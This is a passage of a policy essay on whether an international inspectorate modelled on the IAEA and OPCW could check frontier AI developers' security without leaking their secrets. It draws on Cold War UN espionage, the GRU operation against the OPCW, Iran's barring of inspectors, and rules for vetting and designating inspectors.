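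The secretariat could do little about a violation beyond reporting it. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation, but that Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. The United States and China also have vetoes, so either could block punishment by the Council over its own AI companies. They would have to respond to each other's violations themselves, but the secretariat's reports would give them a common set of facts to argue from.

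An international body might also survive a dispute between rival states better than an exchange of officials would. Russia and the United States both stayed in the OPCW after Russia stopped American missile inspections, and the OPCW still plans hundreds of visits a year. War can still stop an international body's inspections, however. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 after the American and Israeli attacks, and the IAEA (2026) told its board that all its on-the-ground verification there had stopped in February 2026.

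### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share results, and governments would then agree on common standards at summits. Monitoring would begin with documents companies had already published and remote checks that used cryptography to hide the content of a computation. Visits to data centres would come last, to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features in the chips.

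Those standards could cover security. Belfield suggests using the five security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. The highest should withstand the most capable state hackers. According to Belfield, no company in September 2024 met even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Critics of the IAEA analogy say that uranium is a physical substance and AI is only software. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity, which inspectors can see. This is a good answer for an agreement that limits training, but it doesn't help with theft, because a thief can copy the finished weights without either. Belfield also acknowledges that data-centre audits could leak information, and calls for pilot projects to work out procedures that avoid this.

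A related plan from 2023, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international organisation certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators. An American regulator would inspect American developers, and international staff would check whether the regulator did its job. Foreigners would see far less of any company, but China would have to trust American regulators to look for failures by American developers and report them.

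Brundage's version comes closest to an inspectorate for developer security. Its inspectors would visit the largest data centres to check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was carrying model weights out on thumb drives. They would need access and credibility, and Brundage thinks a highly international staff would help with credibility. Details would be the hardest to check, such as whether a company has quietly switched off a safeguard that was slowing it down, since a change like that might take minutes. Brundage suggests that AI systems might do some of this auditing, if governments came to trust them.

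Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model their organisation on the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry, but give it a monitoring network inspired by the 337 facilities that detect nuclear tests. The organisation would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and go to others when something looked unusual or a member state asked. They want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically because states rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

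Most of this design would do little for security. A developer with careless password rules uses as much electricity as one with strict rules, so the network would not detect the difference. A reported break-in could trigger an inspection, but the weights might already have been stolen. An inspectorate would need routine visits to find weaknesses before thieves did, and those visits are also where inspectors learn most.

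Some of the work could begin without any new body. Krawec reviewed 24 of the IAEA's tools and judged that researchers could soon build a public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments without any government's permission. Detailed, confidential inventories of a data centre's hardware would have to wait for an authority with the power to demand them from the owner.

### Pay, tenure and slow procedures

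An inspectorate's quality depends on the people it can hire. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. In a 2026 notice titled *Inspector (P-3)*, the OPCW estimated the pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. In 2025 the IAEA advertised a more senior post, *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Nuclear Fuel Cycle) (P5)*, at about $152,000, tax-free.

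The gap may be smaller in practice than in these figures. Checking developer security takes people who understand networks, buildings and staff vetting, most of whom have never trained a frontier model. They would probably cost less to hire than the engineers in the comparison. The inspectorate would still need a few of those engineers to recognise when a company's explanation of its own systems makes no sense.

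Inspectors also don't stay long. The OPCW, which describes itself as a "non-career organisation", gives new inspectors two-year contracts and normally limits professional staff to seven years. In the 2025 readiness report, its Director-General told member states that the limit made it difficult to keep the right mix of skills and pass on knowledge. Members had already allowed him to rehire former inspectors in November 2024, and he reported that this had a "noticeable positive impact". The IAEA's limit is also normally seven years.

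Procedures set by treaty change slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW's methods from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities advance every six to 24 months. OPCW inspectors may use only equipment whose specifications the organisation's 193 member states have approved. In May 2025, 51 of those states had still not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use. An AI body with only a few members could change its procedures faster. The basics of its work, such as who holds the keys, would change most slowly, but it would need permission to update its methods whenever attackers found new ones.

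### Would a poorly paid inspector be easier to recruit?

A foreign intelligence service looking for a source might well start with an inspector on $105,000 a year whose contract ends in eight months. It might not need to offer a bribe, because a company friendly to the service could legally offer the inspector a job at five times the salary. The move would look like an ordinary career change, and the new employer could then ask how other firms protect their systems.

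The IAEA's limit on how long staff serve makes this worse because it is partly meant to send experts home. *Professional staff*, an IAEA page for applicants, explains that rotation lets member states "benefit from the return of their nationals after gaining expertise". That helps countries that want to run safe reactors, but an AI inspector would return home knowing how a rival country's leading companies defend themselves.

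Low pay and short contracts probably make a secretariat's staff more vulnerable to recruitment as spies than they need to be, but nobody has measured by how much. Higher pay would do little to stop people who spy out of conviction or because someone has threatened their family. Short service limits how many companies one inspector gets to know, and a good inspector with a future in the security industry has a reputation to lose. The alternative, an inspector sent by a rival government, already works for that government and needs no recruiting.

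Money could fix part of the problem. Fifty inspectors paid $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year. If about seven left each year and drew full pay for two years on condition that they didn't work for an AI developer, that would add another $7 million. The total is less than the OPCW sets aside for verification. The United States and China could easily pay it between them, but existing bodies would struggle to find the money. Thirty-two states are behind on their OPCW contributions, and IAEA staff told Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, that the agency's funding has fallen in real terms.

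A paid waiting period would work better against companies than against governments, because a company that broke the rule would have a former inspector on its payroll, where others could find out. A former inspector could go home and talk privately to the security service without leaving such a trace.

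## The case that a secretariat only moves the risk

A government can put pressure on its citizens while they work as inspectors for an international body. An inspector from Shanghai or Chicago still depends on his home government for a passport. He probably has parents in that country, and may need a job there in seven years. The government can use all of this against him even though his oath forbids taking its instructions, and his colleagues may never notice. If so, a secretariat sends much the same people into an AI company under a different employer, and the risk of espionage remains.

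### The weak points of a neutral employer

An American company that admits six Chinese officials at least knows whom they work for. If a secretariat sends six inspectors from six countries, including China, the company has to wonder whether a government has recruited any of them, and each could be working for a different one.

The secretariat couldn't do much to find out whether a government had recruited any of its staff as spies. When an American inspector returned from a Russian missile base, the FBI could investigate whether Russian intelligence had approached him. An international organisation can hire guards and network engineers and ask its staff to report suspicious offers, but it can't tap a telephone or recruit a foreign intelligence officer who knows which of its employees are spies. It depends on the police and security service of its host country, and on tips from member states,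 some of which may be doing the recruiting.

The secretariat's files would also be unusually valuable to spies. If the United States and China inspected each other, Beijing would hold the records of American companies' security weaknesses and Washington would hold those of Chinese companies. A Russian spy who wanted both sets would have to get into two governments with long experience of keeping secrets. A secretariat would keep both sets in one place, along with those of any British, French or Korean developers, probably in the same format so that its staff could compare them. Some of these companies could also be military suppliers, since Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.

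Companies might also be less careful with visitors they believe to be neutral. American officials rehearsed for Soviet inspectors because they expected spies among them, but a company might not rehearse for a friendly Finnish inspector. An engineer who would say nothing in front of a Chinese colonel might tell the Finn why the night staff ignore a particular alarm. If the Finn then told someone in Beijing, the company would have revealed more than it would have to the colonel.

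### Soviet staff at the United Nations

During the Cold War, the Soviet government kept control over citizens who had sworn to serve international bodies. In 1984 the UN and its agencies employed 773 Soviet citizens, 69 of them at the IAEA, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). UN and IAEA rules barred staff from taking instructions from governments, but the committee concluded that the Soviet missions to the UN directed their citizens' work anyway, and that about a quarter of the Soviets in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The others had to help the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, when asked.

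Moscow did this through secondment, in which a government lends its own employee to an international body and usually expects the person back. The Foreign Ministry nominated Soviet citizens for UN jobs and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them, while the KGB invented careers for its own officers to put on the forms. The Soviet mission supervised these employees abroad and graded their work. Every year they had to estimate how valuable their UN post was to the Soviet operation.

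Soviet staff at the UN also handed their entire salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission, who gave them back what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus ten per cent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that Moscow collected about $20 million a year this way. Higher pay might protect an AI secretariat's inspectors from bribery, but it would do little for an inspector whose government took the money.

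A UN job also gave spies cover. UN identification did not show nationality, and Soviet employees of the UN did not face the travel restrictions that applied to Soviet diplomats. In 1973 Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer working as a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference on Long Island. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered money for specific classified ones. He left the country after a quiet American protest. Kirill Chekotillo, an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, visited American research institutes while posing as a German who worked on the law of the sea. The institutes were apparently less guarded because they thought he was neutral, and he gathered information on American ocean research. He resigned when the United States complained to the Secretary-General.

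Neither man was an inspector. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that Soviet staff at the IAEA used jobs in libraries and research offices to reach Western equipment, software and publications, but it gave no example of an inspector taking secrets from a nuclear plant. The committee estimated that a quarter of the Soviets in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The same share of the 69 Soviets at the IAEA would have been about 17, but the estimate did not cover the agency.

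That estimate may be too high, because American intelligence agencies prepared the report for the committee and had reasons to make the threat look large. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* gives a similar FBI estimate, that about 30 per cent of Soviet UN employees were KGB officers, but the two estimates may rest on the same files. Even if the true share was half the committee's estimate, one in eight Soviet employees of the Secretariat would have been a spy.

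The United States, as host, had trouble curbing Soviet espionage at the UN. The Reagan administration ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170 over two years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*. Officials described the order as part of a broad campaign against espionage, and one said they had delayed it to avoid embarrassing Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Order for Soviet U.N. Staff Cut Long Planned, U.S. Says*. But the order applied to diplomats, not to Soviet employees of the Secretariat. Congress could restrict those employees' travel, but the Secretary-General decided whom to employ. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that he had blocked some Soviet personnel moves but also needed Moscow's support for his diplomacy. The head of an AI secretariat would likewise need the goodwill of Washington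 and Beijing.

### What happened to an employee who broke with Moscow

Moscow also feared that Soviet citizens working at the UN would defect, which is partly why it sent few of them before 1954. Vladimir Yakimetz, who had joined the UN in 1977, defected in 1983. On 8 February his UN superior told him of plans to request an extension of his contract, which ran until 26 December. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day, and the day after that he resigned from his positions in the Soviet government.

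The UN let Yakimetz's contract run out. The International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987) recounts that an aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that Soviet consent to an extension was essential and that the Soviets had refused. Yakimetz challenged the decision before the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which held that renewing a secondment required the consent of the government that had lent him, but that the law did not stop the Secretary-General from offering him a permanent post.

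The tribunal ruled against Yakimetz, and in May 1987 the International Court of Justice decided by eleven votes to three that the tribunal had not misread the UN Charter. The court reviewed the tribunal's legal reasoning and did not retry the case. In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, Schwebel argued that the Secretary-General had never seriously considered Yakimetz for a permanent post. He complained that the majority could not produce "one scrap of evidence" to the contrary, and pointed out that the Secretary-General had barred Yakimetz from UN premises soon after the resignation.

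No secrets leaked in this case, but it matters for staffing an inspectorate because a seconded inspector who refuses to describe a laboratory to his own intelligence service could lose both his international job and his career at home. An AI treaty could reduce that pressure by forbidding secondment and guaranteeing a full term to any inspector who falls out with his government, but it could not protect his parents from that government.

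### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The clearest case of a government spying through an international inspectorate is UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them, and it depended on the United States and others for equipment and intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's access and monitoring equipment as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. This exposed Iraqi military secrets unrelated to the commission's task and left UNSCOM unable to rebut Iraq's long-standing accusation that its inspectors were spies. The inspectors had left Iraq before American and British bombing in December 1998, and UN weapons inspectors did not resume their search until November 2002.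 They then worked for a new body, UNMOVIC, which hired them as UN employees. Inspectors no longer had a second employer at home, and it was harder for a government to put an intelligence officer on the team by lending one. The change did not address hidden equipment or secret recruitment, and UNMOVIC still needed governments to tell it where to look. UNMOVIC operated in Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003, too short a time to judge whether the change worked.

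### Spying from outside

A foreign service can also steal an inspectorate's secrets without having an agent on the staff. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence, with British help, disrupted a Russian operation against the OPCW in The Hague, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four GRU officers had flown in on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car at the hotel next to the OPCW's offices, with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the boot. The equipment was running when the Dutch intervened, according to the ministry's full account, which ASDNews carried as *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018).

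The Dutch put the four men on a flight to Moscow. The Lincoln Daily News reported that the Dutch did not prosecute them because they regarded the operation as a military matter rather than a police one. In October 2018 American prosecutors charged the four and three other GRU officers with hacking, but no court has tried the charges. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the team had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that analysed samples for the OPCW. The laboratory was examining the agent that Britain had linked to the poisoning of a former GRU officer.

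According to the Dutch, the men were still preparing to break into the OPCW's network, so they may have got nothing that day. But the Justice Department says the GRU sent such teams abroad when hacking from Russia had failed to get the passwords or access it wanted. Nobody has said whether earlier attempts on the OPCW succeeded. Equipment the team left behind held traces of earlier work at hotels in Switzerland and Malaysia.

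The Dutch government had to protect the OPCW because it was the host. Dutch officials briefed the organisation's Director-General on the alleged Russian cyber attack the day they made it public, nearly six months after it happened, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. This supports the sceptic's point that a secretariat can't defend itself, though here the host protected it well. An AI secretariat would therefore want its headquarters in a country with a capable security service and no leading AI company of its own, although that security service would also be in the best position to bug the building.

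In May 2025 the IAEA told its member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said this went back a few years. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that, when asked, he denied the documents were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed on, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. Iran called the accusation slander and said the agency had offered no proof, in a statement the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

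Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) report in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the documents Iran obtained included questions inspectors intended to ask on coming visits. Iran would have had time to prepare its answers, and the IAEA warned that the loss could make its inspections there less effective. They note that the IAEA did not explain how Iran got the documents, so an insider, a hacker or a careless member state could have been responsible. Iran also removed experienced inspectors from its approved list.

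In this case the inspected state was spying on the inspectors, which is the reverse of what an AI company would fear most, but the stolen documents were the kind that could hurt a company. If a secretariat planned to ask a Californian developer why its building passes stayed active after employees left, anyone who read the question would know to try a former employee's pass. Governments would also hesitate to warn the secretariat about a weakness if they expected the warning to leak.

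The United States, which paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, has spied on the agency too. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted phone calls between the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for material to force him out. Three officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing, though some people in the administration thought ElBaradei sounded too soft on Iran. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had "always assumed that this kind of thing goes on."

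The attempt failed. Pomper reported in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* that no rival candidate came forward by the end-of-year deadline, and ElBaradei won a third term. Linzer mentions no loss of secrets about nuclear plants, but the Americans did learn how the agency's head dealt with a government that his inspectors were investigating. The risk for an AI secretariat is that a government could overhear its head discussing a damning report on one of that government's companies, and start putting pressure on him before he published it. Such pressure worked in 2002, when the United States forced out the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, after he tried to involve his organisation in the search for suspected chemical weapons in Iraq.

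### Are national governments any safer?

Defenders of a secretariat can reply that hackers steal from national governments and companies too. The GRU group behind the operation in The Hague also broke into the email account of an official at the US Anti-Doping Agency and into the networks of its Canadian counterpart. It also sent phishing emails to employees of Westinghouse, the American nuclear company, to steal their passwords, according to the Justice Department. National officials can be disloyal as well. Arne Treholt, a member of Norway's delegation to the UN, met his KGB handler in the UN library in New York, and a Norwegian court later convicted him of spying for Moscow.

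A Chinese ministry's files on American companies would therefore not be safe from Russia. But this reply doesn't address the concentration of secrets. A thief would get reports on American developers from the ministry, but on both American and Chinese developers from the secretariat. The secretariat could reduce this difference by keeping its detailed findings at the inspected sites. Under IAEA agreements, inspectors already examine some sensitive information only on the inspected state's premises, according to Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

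Those agreements also allow the state to send escorts with the inspectors. An AI company could follow the same security rules for a Finnish inspector as for a Chinese colonel, which would remove most of the danger that its staff would relax. This would take little extra work, since the company would have to write the rules anyway if it expected even one Chinese inspector on an international team.

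### A partial leak and a rival's full report

A rival government can brief and question its own inspectors as it likes. To get as much from a secretariat, it would have to recruit an inspector and keep the relationship secret for years, and that inspector might never visit the company it cares about. Exposure could also hurt it, since other members would have a reason to demand stricter rules for its citizens. So for an American company worried mainly about China, a secretariat probably does reduce what Beijing learns from a typical visit.

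This comparison depends on where the leak occurs. A recruited inspector who visits two companies a year can leak information about those two, while a recruited records clerk at headquarters could copy the reports on every company inspected, including companies that China's own officials would never have inspected under a two-party agreement. Moscow sought such posts at the UN. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the KGB wanted the personnel office because its files showed which employees had money troubles or other weaknesses, and the KGB could read some of the UN's coded cables.

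Even a small leak can be enough for a theft, because a thief needs only one way in. Three pages of an eighty-page report would help a rival a great deal if they described an unguarded connection to the model weights.

### Counting the leaks that nobody found

The IAEA and the OPCW have inspected for decades, and only a handful of serious cases are public. In 1991 Greco judged that cases of alleged misconduct by IAEA staff had been "few and not very significant". Even the internal OPCW papers on the Douma attack became public through a dispute over the organisation's findings, not through the theft of an inspected plant's secrets. UNSCOM is the exception, but it was a temporary body that borrowed its staff from governments and worked in a hostile country. A well-run secretariat could fairly argue that the IAEA's record is a better guide than UNSCOM's to how it would perform.

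That record comes from inspecting things less useful to steal than a frontier AI model. An IAEA inspector who counts fuel rods at a power station learns little that a foreign intelligence service would want, so the services may have seen little reason to recruit most IAEA inspectors.

The public cases are also only those that somebody detected and chose to reveal. According to ASDNews, the Dutch government said in 2018 that it rarely disclosed its intelligence services' findings, and that it had done so this time to make it harder for the Russian officers to work abroad again. If governments detect half of all leaks from international inspectorates and publish one in ten of those they detect, five public cases would mean about a hundred leaks. If they detect and publish nearly all of them, five public cases would mean five or six. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which is closer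 to the truth, and the services don't know about the leaks they missed.

Some leaks are much easier to detect than others. Dutch officers could seize a car boot full of radio equipment, and the IAEA could recognise its own documents in Iranian hands. An inspector who memorises a weakness leaves no such evidence. The public record therefore probably overstates how common hacking is relative to betrayal by inspectors.

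Nobody can compare the number of spies caught in secretariats with the number caught among rival-state inspectors, because a rival-state inspector's job is to report to his own government. An American who inspected a Russian missile base, for example, did not leak anything by telling his government what he had seen.

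## Nationality, consent and vetting: who gets onto the inspection team

A host can't check what inspectors remember when they leave, but it can have a say in who they are. Russia saw the names of American inspectors and could object to them before they counted warheads at its bases. The IAEA and the OPCW also have to submit their inspectors' names to the states they inspect. Arms control specialists call a state's acceptance of a named inspector "designation" and the withdrawal of that acceptance "de-designation". These rules would help an AI company worried about spies because they apply before the inspectors have seen anything. But they also let a host keep out the people most likely to catch it breaking the agreement.

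### Grounds for refusing an inspector

Under New START, each government sent the other a list of proposed inspectors for approval. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative has posted online, let a government have an approved inspector removed only if it had charged, convicted or expelled him, or if he had broken the inspection rules. The other government then had to bring him home promptly and take him off its list. The crew who flew the inspectors in had less protection, since the host could have a pilot removed simply by deciding that he was unacceptable.

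Those reasons did not cover secret intelligence a host had about an inspector. Suppose a source in Moscow told the FBI that an inspector whom Washington had already accepted was a GRU officer. To remove him, the Americans would have had to charge or expel him, which might have exposed the source and would have invited Russia to do the same to an American. They may not have minded much, because American escorts already treated every Russian inspector as a possible spy.

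The IAEA's rules give the host more power over the list. Under the agency's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the Director General sends the state each inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the inspector, who can't inspect there until it does. It can also object to an inspector at any later time, without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose somebody else.

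A state could abuse this right by refusing one name after another. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board of Governors, which considers "appropriate action". The model agreement does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what the Board should do about them. The Board can call on the state to act without delay. If the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. A state can probably refuse quite a few inspectors before such a report becomes likely.

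The OPCW's rules make it harder for a state to stall. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors. A state accepts any inspector it doesn't refuse in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. It can still object later, again without giving a reason, but the objection takes effect only 30 days later. If refusals leave the organisation with too few inspectors, its Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states.

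| | New START | IAEA model agreement | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes inspectors | The rival government | The Director General | The secretariat |
| Reason needed to remove an accepted inspector | Charge, conviction, expulsion or a broken rule | None | None |
| When the removal takes effect | Promptly | Immediately | After 30 days, but not for an inspection already announced |
| Who handles repeated refusals | The two governments | The Board of Governors | The Executive Council |

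The OPCW's ban on removing people from an announced team would matter at an AI company. Without it, a company that had neglected its login controls could see a specialist in login systems on the team list and ask its government to remove her. The IAEA's notices of routine inspections also name the inspectors, but INFCIRC/153 contains no such ban.

Under this rule, a host that discovers a spy on the team two days before a visit still has to let him in. The OPCW's rules for challenge inspections partly solve this problem by letting the host, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a site. Under a similar rule, an AI company could keep a suspect inspector in the meeting room while a colleague checked the servers.

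A host state's right to refuse an inspector without giving a reason helps states that cheat, but honest states need it too. If American officials had to justify every refusal, they might have to choose between revealing a secret, such as a wiretap or a source in a foreign ministry, and letting the inspector in. If they can refuse without explanation, they can use everything their security services know to protect the company being inspected.

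### When one state accuses another

Nationality matters most when one government has accused another. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (FAS's copy), the OPCW's Director-General picks the team for a challenge inspection from a separate list of specially designated inspectors. Nobody from the accusing or accused state may be on the team.

The accusing state may, however, send an observer. The observer can stay in touch with their embassy throughout and make recommendations to the team, which must keep them informed about the inspection and its findings. The host decides how much of the site the observer sees. It can turn the observer away, but the final report will record that it did.

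If an AI treaty copied these rules and China accused an American company of leaving its weights exposed, no Chinese inspector would enter the building. But a Chinese observer could wait outside and hear what the inspectors had found, including any unguarded route to the weights, and he would have no obligations to the secretariat. The risk to the company's secrets would be much the same as if it had admitted a Chinese inspector, except that the observer would hear a summary instead of seeing the servers himself.

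An AI treaty could exclude the accusing state's observer, or let him watch only the procedure. China would then have less reason to believe a report that cleared the company. The OPCW's members presumably allowed an observer so that the accuser could see for itself that the inspectors had tried to find a violation.

### How Iran used its veto

In January 2023 an IAEA inspector, a Russian expert on enrichment, noticed that Iran had altered a cluster of centrifuges without telling the agency. The change had pushed uranium enrichment to 83.7 per cent, a record for Iran and close to the roughly 90 per cent that counts as weapons-grade. Later that year Iran withdrew the inspector's designation, according to diplomats quoted in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023).

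In September Iran removed several more. Grossi said the same day that the agency had in effect lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement allowed this but called the way Iran had done it unprecedented. The agency wouldn't say how many inspectors it had lost. One diplomat told reporters that it had lost eight, all French or German, and that only one enrichment expert remained on the team for Iran.

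The agency still had more than a hundred inspectors assigned to the country, so Iran had removed fewer than one in ten. But another diplomat thought probably fewer than five other enrichment experts with the necessary knowledge were available. The diplomat said few countries had such people and that those countries were "very reluctant" to release them. The barred inspectors had also visited the Iranian plants for years, and a newcomer would have struggled to notice a subtle change.

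Iran gave a political reason for withdrawing the inspectors' designation. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, said that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had misused the agency's Board, according to Axios' *IAEA*. That week the four governments had criticised Iran at a Board meeting, and dozens of other countries had joined a statement about its lack of cooperation. *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, also presents the withdrawal as a response to the Western statement and cites Article 9 of Iran's safeguards agreement as the legal basis.

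Retaliation plausibly explains Iran's choice of the French and German inspectors, but not the Russian, whose government Iran had not blamed and who had just caught Iran making an undeclared change. Iran may have wanted to punish two European governments, to get rid of the inspectors who knew its plants best, or both. Nobody outside the Iranian government can be sure, because Iran didn't have to justify its choice of any individual.

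The Board is supposed to step in when repeated refusals of inspectors impede inspections. Grossi said Iran's refusal had impeded them directly and severely, but Iran could reply that it still accepted more than ninety inspectors. An AI company's government could exploit the same weakness by accepting most of a secretariat's staff and refusing the five people who knew how to test the network inside a cluster of AI chips. Inspections would continue, but the remaining inspectors would be able to check only things like the fences and the visitors' log.

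One remedy would be for an AI treaty to require each host to keep, say, four accepted inspectors in each speciality, and to choose a replacement with similar experience whenever it refused somebody. The OPCW already expects each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for availability and rotation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has proposed lists of inspectors whom both sides approve in advance, which would also mean that arguments about names took place earlier, at a calmer time.

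A strict limit on refusals would be riskier. If a host could refuse only five people and all five were real spies, it would have to admit the sixth even if that person was a spy too. The treaty could instead leave the right to refuse unlimited and require the secretariat to report what each refusal kept it from checking. If China refused every network specialist, the secretariat would report that it had not been able to check the company's network, and Washington could decide how to interpret that. Iran's case suggests that this would deter refusals only modestly, because Iran accepted a good deal of public condemnation. But it would at least prevent the secretariat from issuing a clean report based on a weak team's inspection.

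### Too few people to choose from

The IAEA and the OPCW want the best inspectors but also want them from many countries, partly because the member states that fund them want their own citizens on the staff. The OPCW's rules for challenge inspectors call for both the necessary skill and training and selection on "as wide a geographical basis as possible".

It is rarely hard to find chemical inspectors who are both expert and acceptable to the inspected state, because dozens of countries have a chemical industry and people who know how a plant works. It is harder in uranium enrichment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency found when Iran barred French and German inspectors. The problem is probably worse in frontier AI, because nearly all the companies that train the largest models are in the United States or China, and few people elsewhere have ever worked at that scale.

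Suppose a secretariat manages to hire twenty people with that experience, ten of them American, six Chinese and four from other countries. It plans a visit to a company in Hangzhou. China refuses the ten Americans, and the secretariat won't send the Chinese inspectors because Washington wouldn't believe them. That leaves four, one of them a Canadian whom China also refuses because she spent eight years at a company in California. The remaining three would also have to cover every American company, because Washington would refuse the Chinese inspectors and Beijing wouldn't trust the American ones.

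The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections would have the same effect by law. In a treaty between only the United States and China, it would exclude all American and Chinese citizens whenever one government accused the other, so all the inspectors would have to come from countries that had not signed.

The shortage of qualified inspectors is less severe for developer security than for most other subjects of an AI agreement, because banks, telephone companies and defence ministries in many countries employ people who can check most of a company's defences. A team of six might need only one member who had worked at a frontier company, but some judgments would depend on that person. Suppose a company says that 300 researchers must have direct access to the model weights. A bank auditor can check that 300 do, but it takes someone who has done the research to judge whether most of them could work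 through an interface that prevents copying the weights.

Many of the best people at breaking into networks learned to do it in a military or intelligence service, the kind of background that leads a host to refuse an inspector. A secretariat that hired strictly on merit would therefore get more refusals than one that hired only people without that background, whose experience would be less relevant.

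Nationality is also only a rough guide to whom an inspector might help. The Canadian from the example has a neutral passport, but she may own shares in her old employer, which competes with the company she inspects. A German inspector might have a wife whose parents live in Shanghai. An American citizen born in China might have no contact with the country, and would rightly resent being refused because of his birthplace.

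The IAEA sends the host an inspector's nationality, qualifications, grade and any other relevant particulars, and the OPCW adds a description of professional experience. An AI treaty should require more, such as a candidate's former employers, shareholdings and all citizenships. The host could then object to an actual conflict of interest and would have less need to refuse whole nationalities. But the secretariat would be collecting the kind of file that the KGB wanted from the UN's personnel office.

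### Who can check an inspector's past?

A secretariat would also have to rely on governments to check whether the particulars are true. The United States once ran a formal system for vetting its own citizens at the UN, and that system's history is a warning to anyone designing a new one.

In the early 1950s a Senate committee accused a group of American UN employees of communist activity or espionage, and some refused to answer its questions under oath. *U.N. Judgment Day*, a hostile press article of the period, complained that Secretary-General Trygve Lie seemed unable to decide whether the UN's rules let him dismiss Americans for disloyalty to their own government. UN staff may not take instructions from any government, so it was reasonable to be unsure whether their jobs required loyalty to Washington.

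In January 1953, President Truman's Executive Order 10422 introduced loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN, or applied to, and for other international bodies that agreed to take part. In the version that the National Archives publishes, the government's personnel office passed any damaging information to the FBI for a full investigation. The FBI reported to an International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, which gave an opinion on the person's loyalty to the United States. The Secretary of State then told the organisation whether there was a reasonable doubt about that loyalty. According to the First Circuit's *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the World Health Organization had such an arrangement with the United States from 1953, and apparently with no other country. The United States therefore had an official channel for some thirty years to tell an international employer which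 American citizens it had doubts about.

American courts ended the loyalty programme. In the Ozonoff case, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with a man who had challenged the loyalty investigation. On 8 April 1986 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania went further in *Hinton v. Devine* and held the whole programme unconstitutional. According to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, the court found that the programme violated Americans' First Amendment rights to free speech and association. The court forbade the government to advise any international organisation on the loyalty of the plaintiff, William Hinton, "or any other United States citizen".

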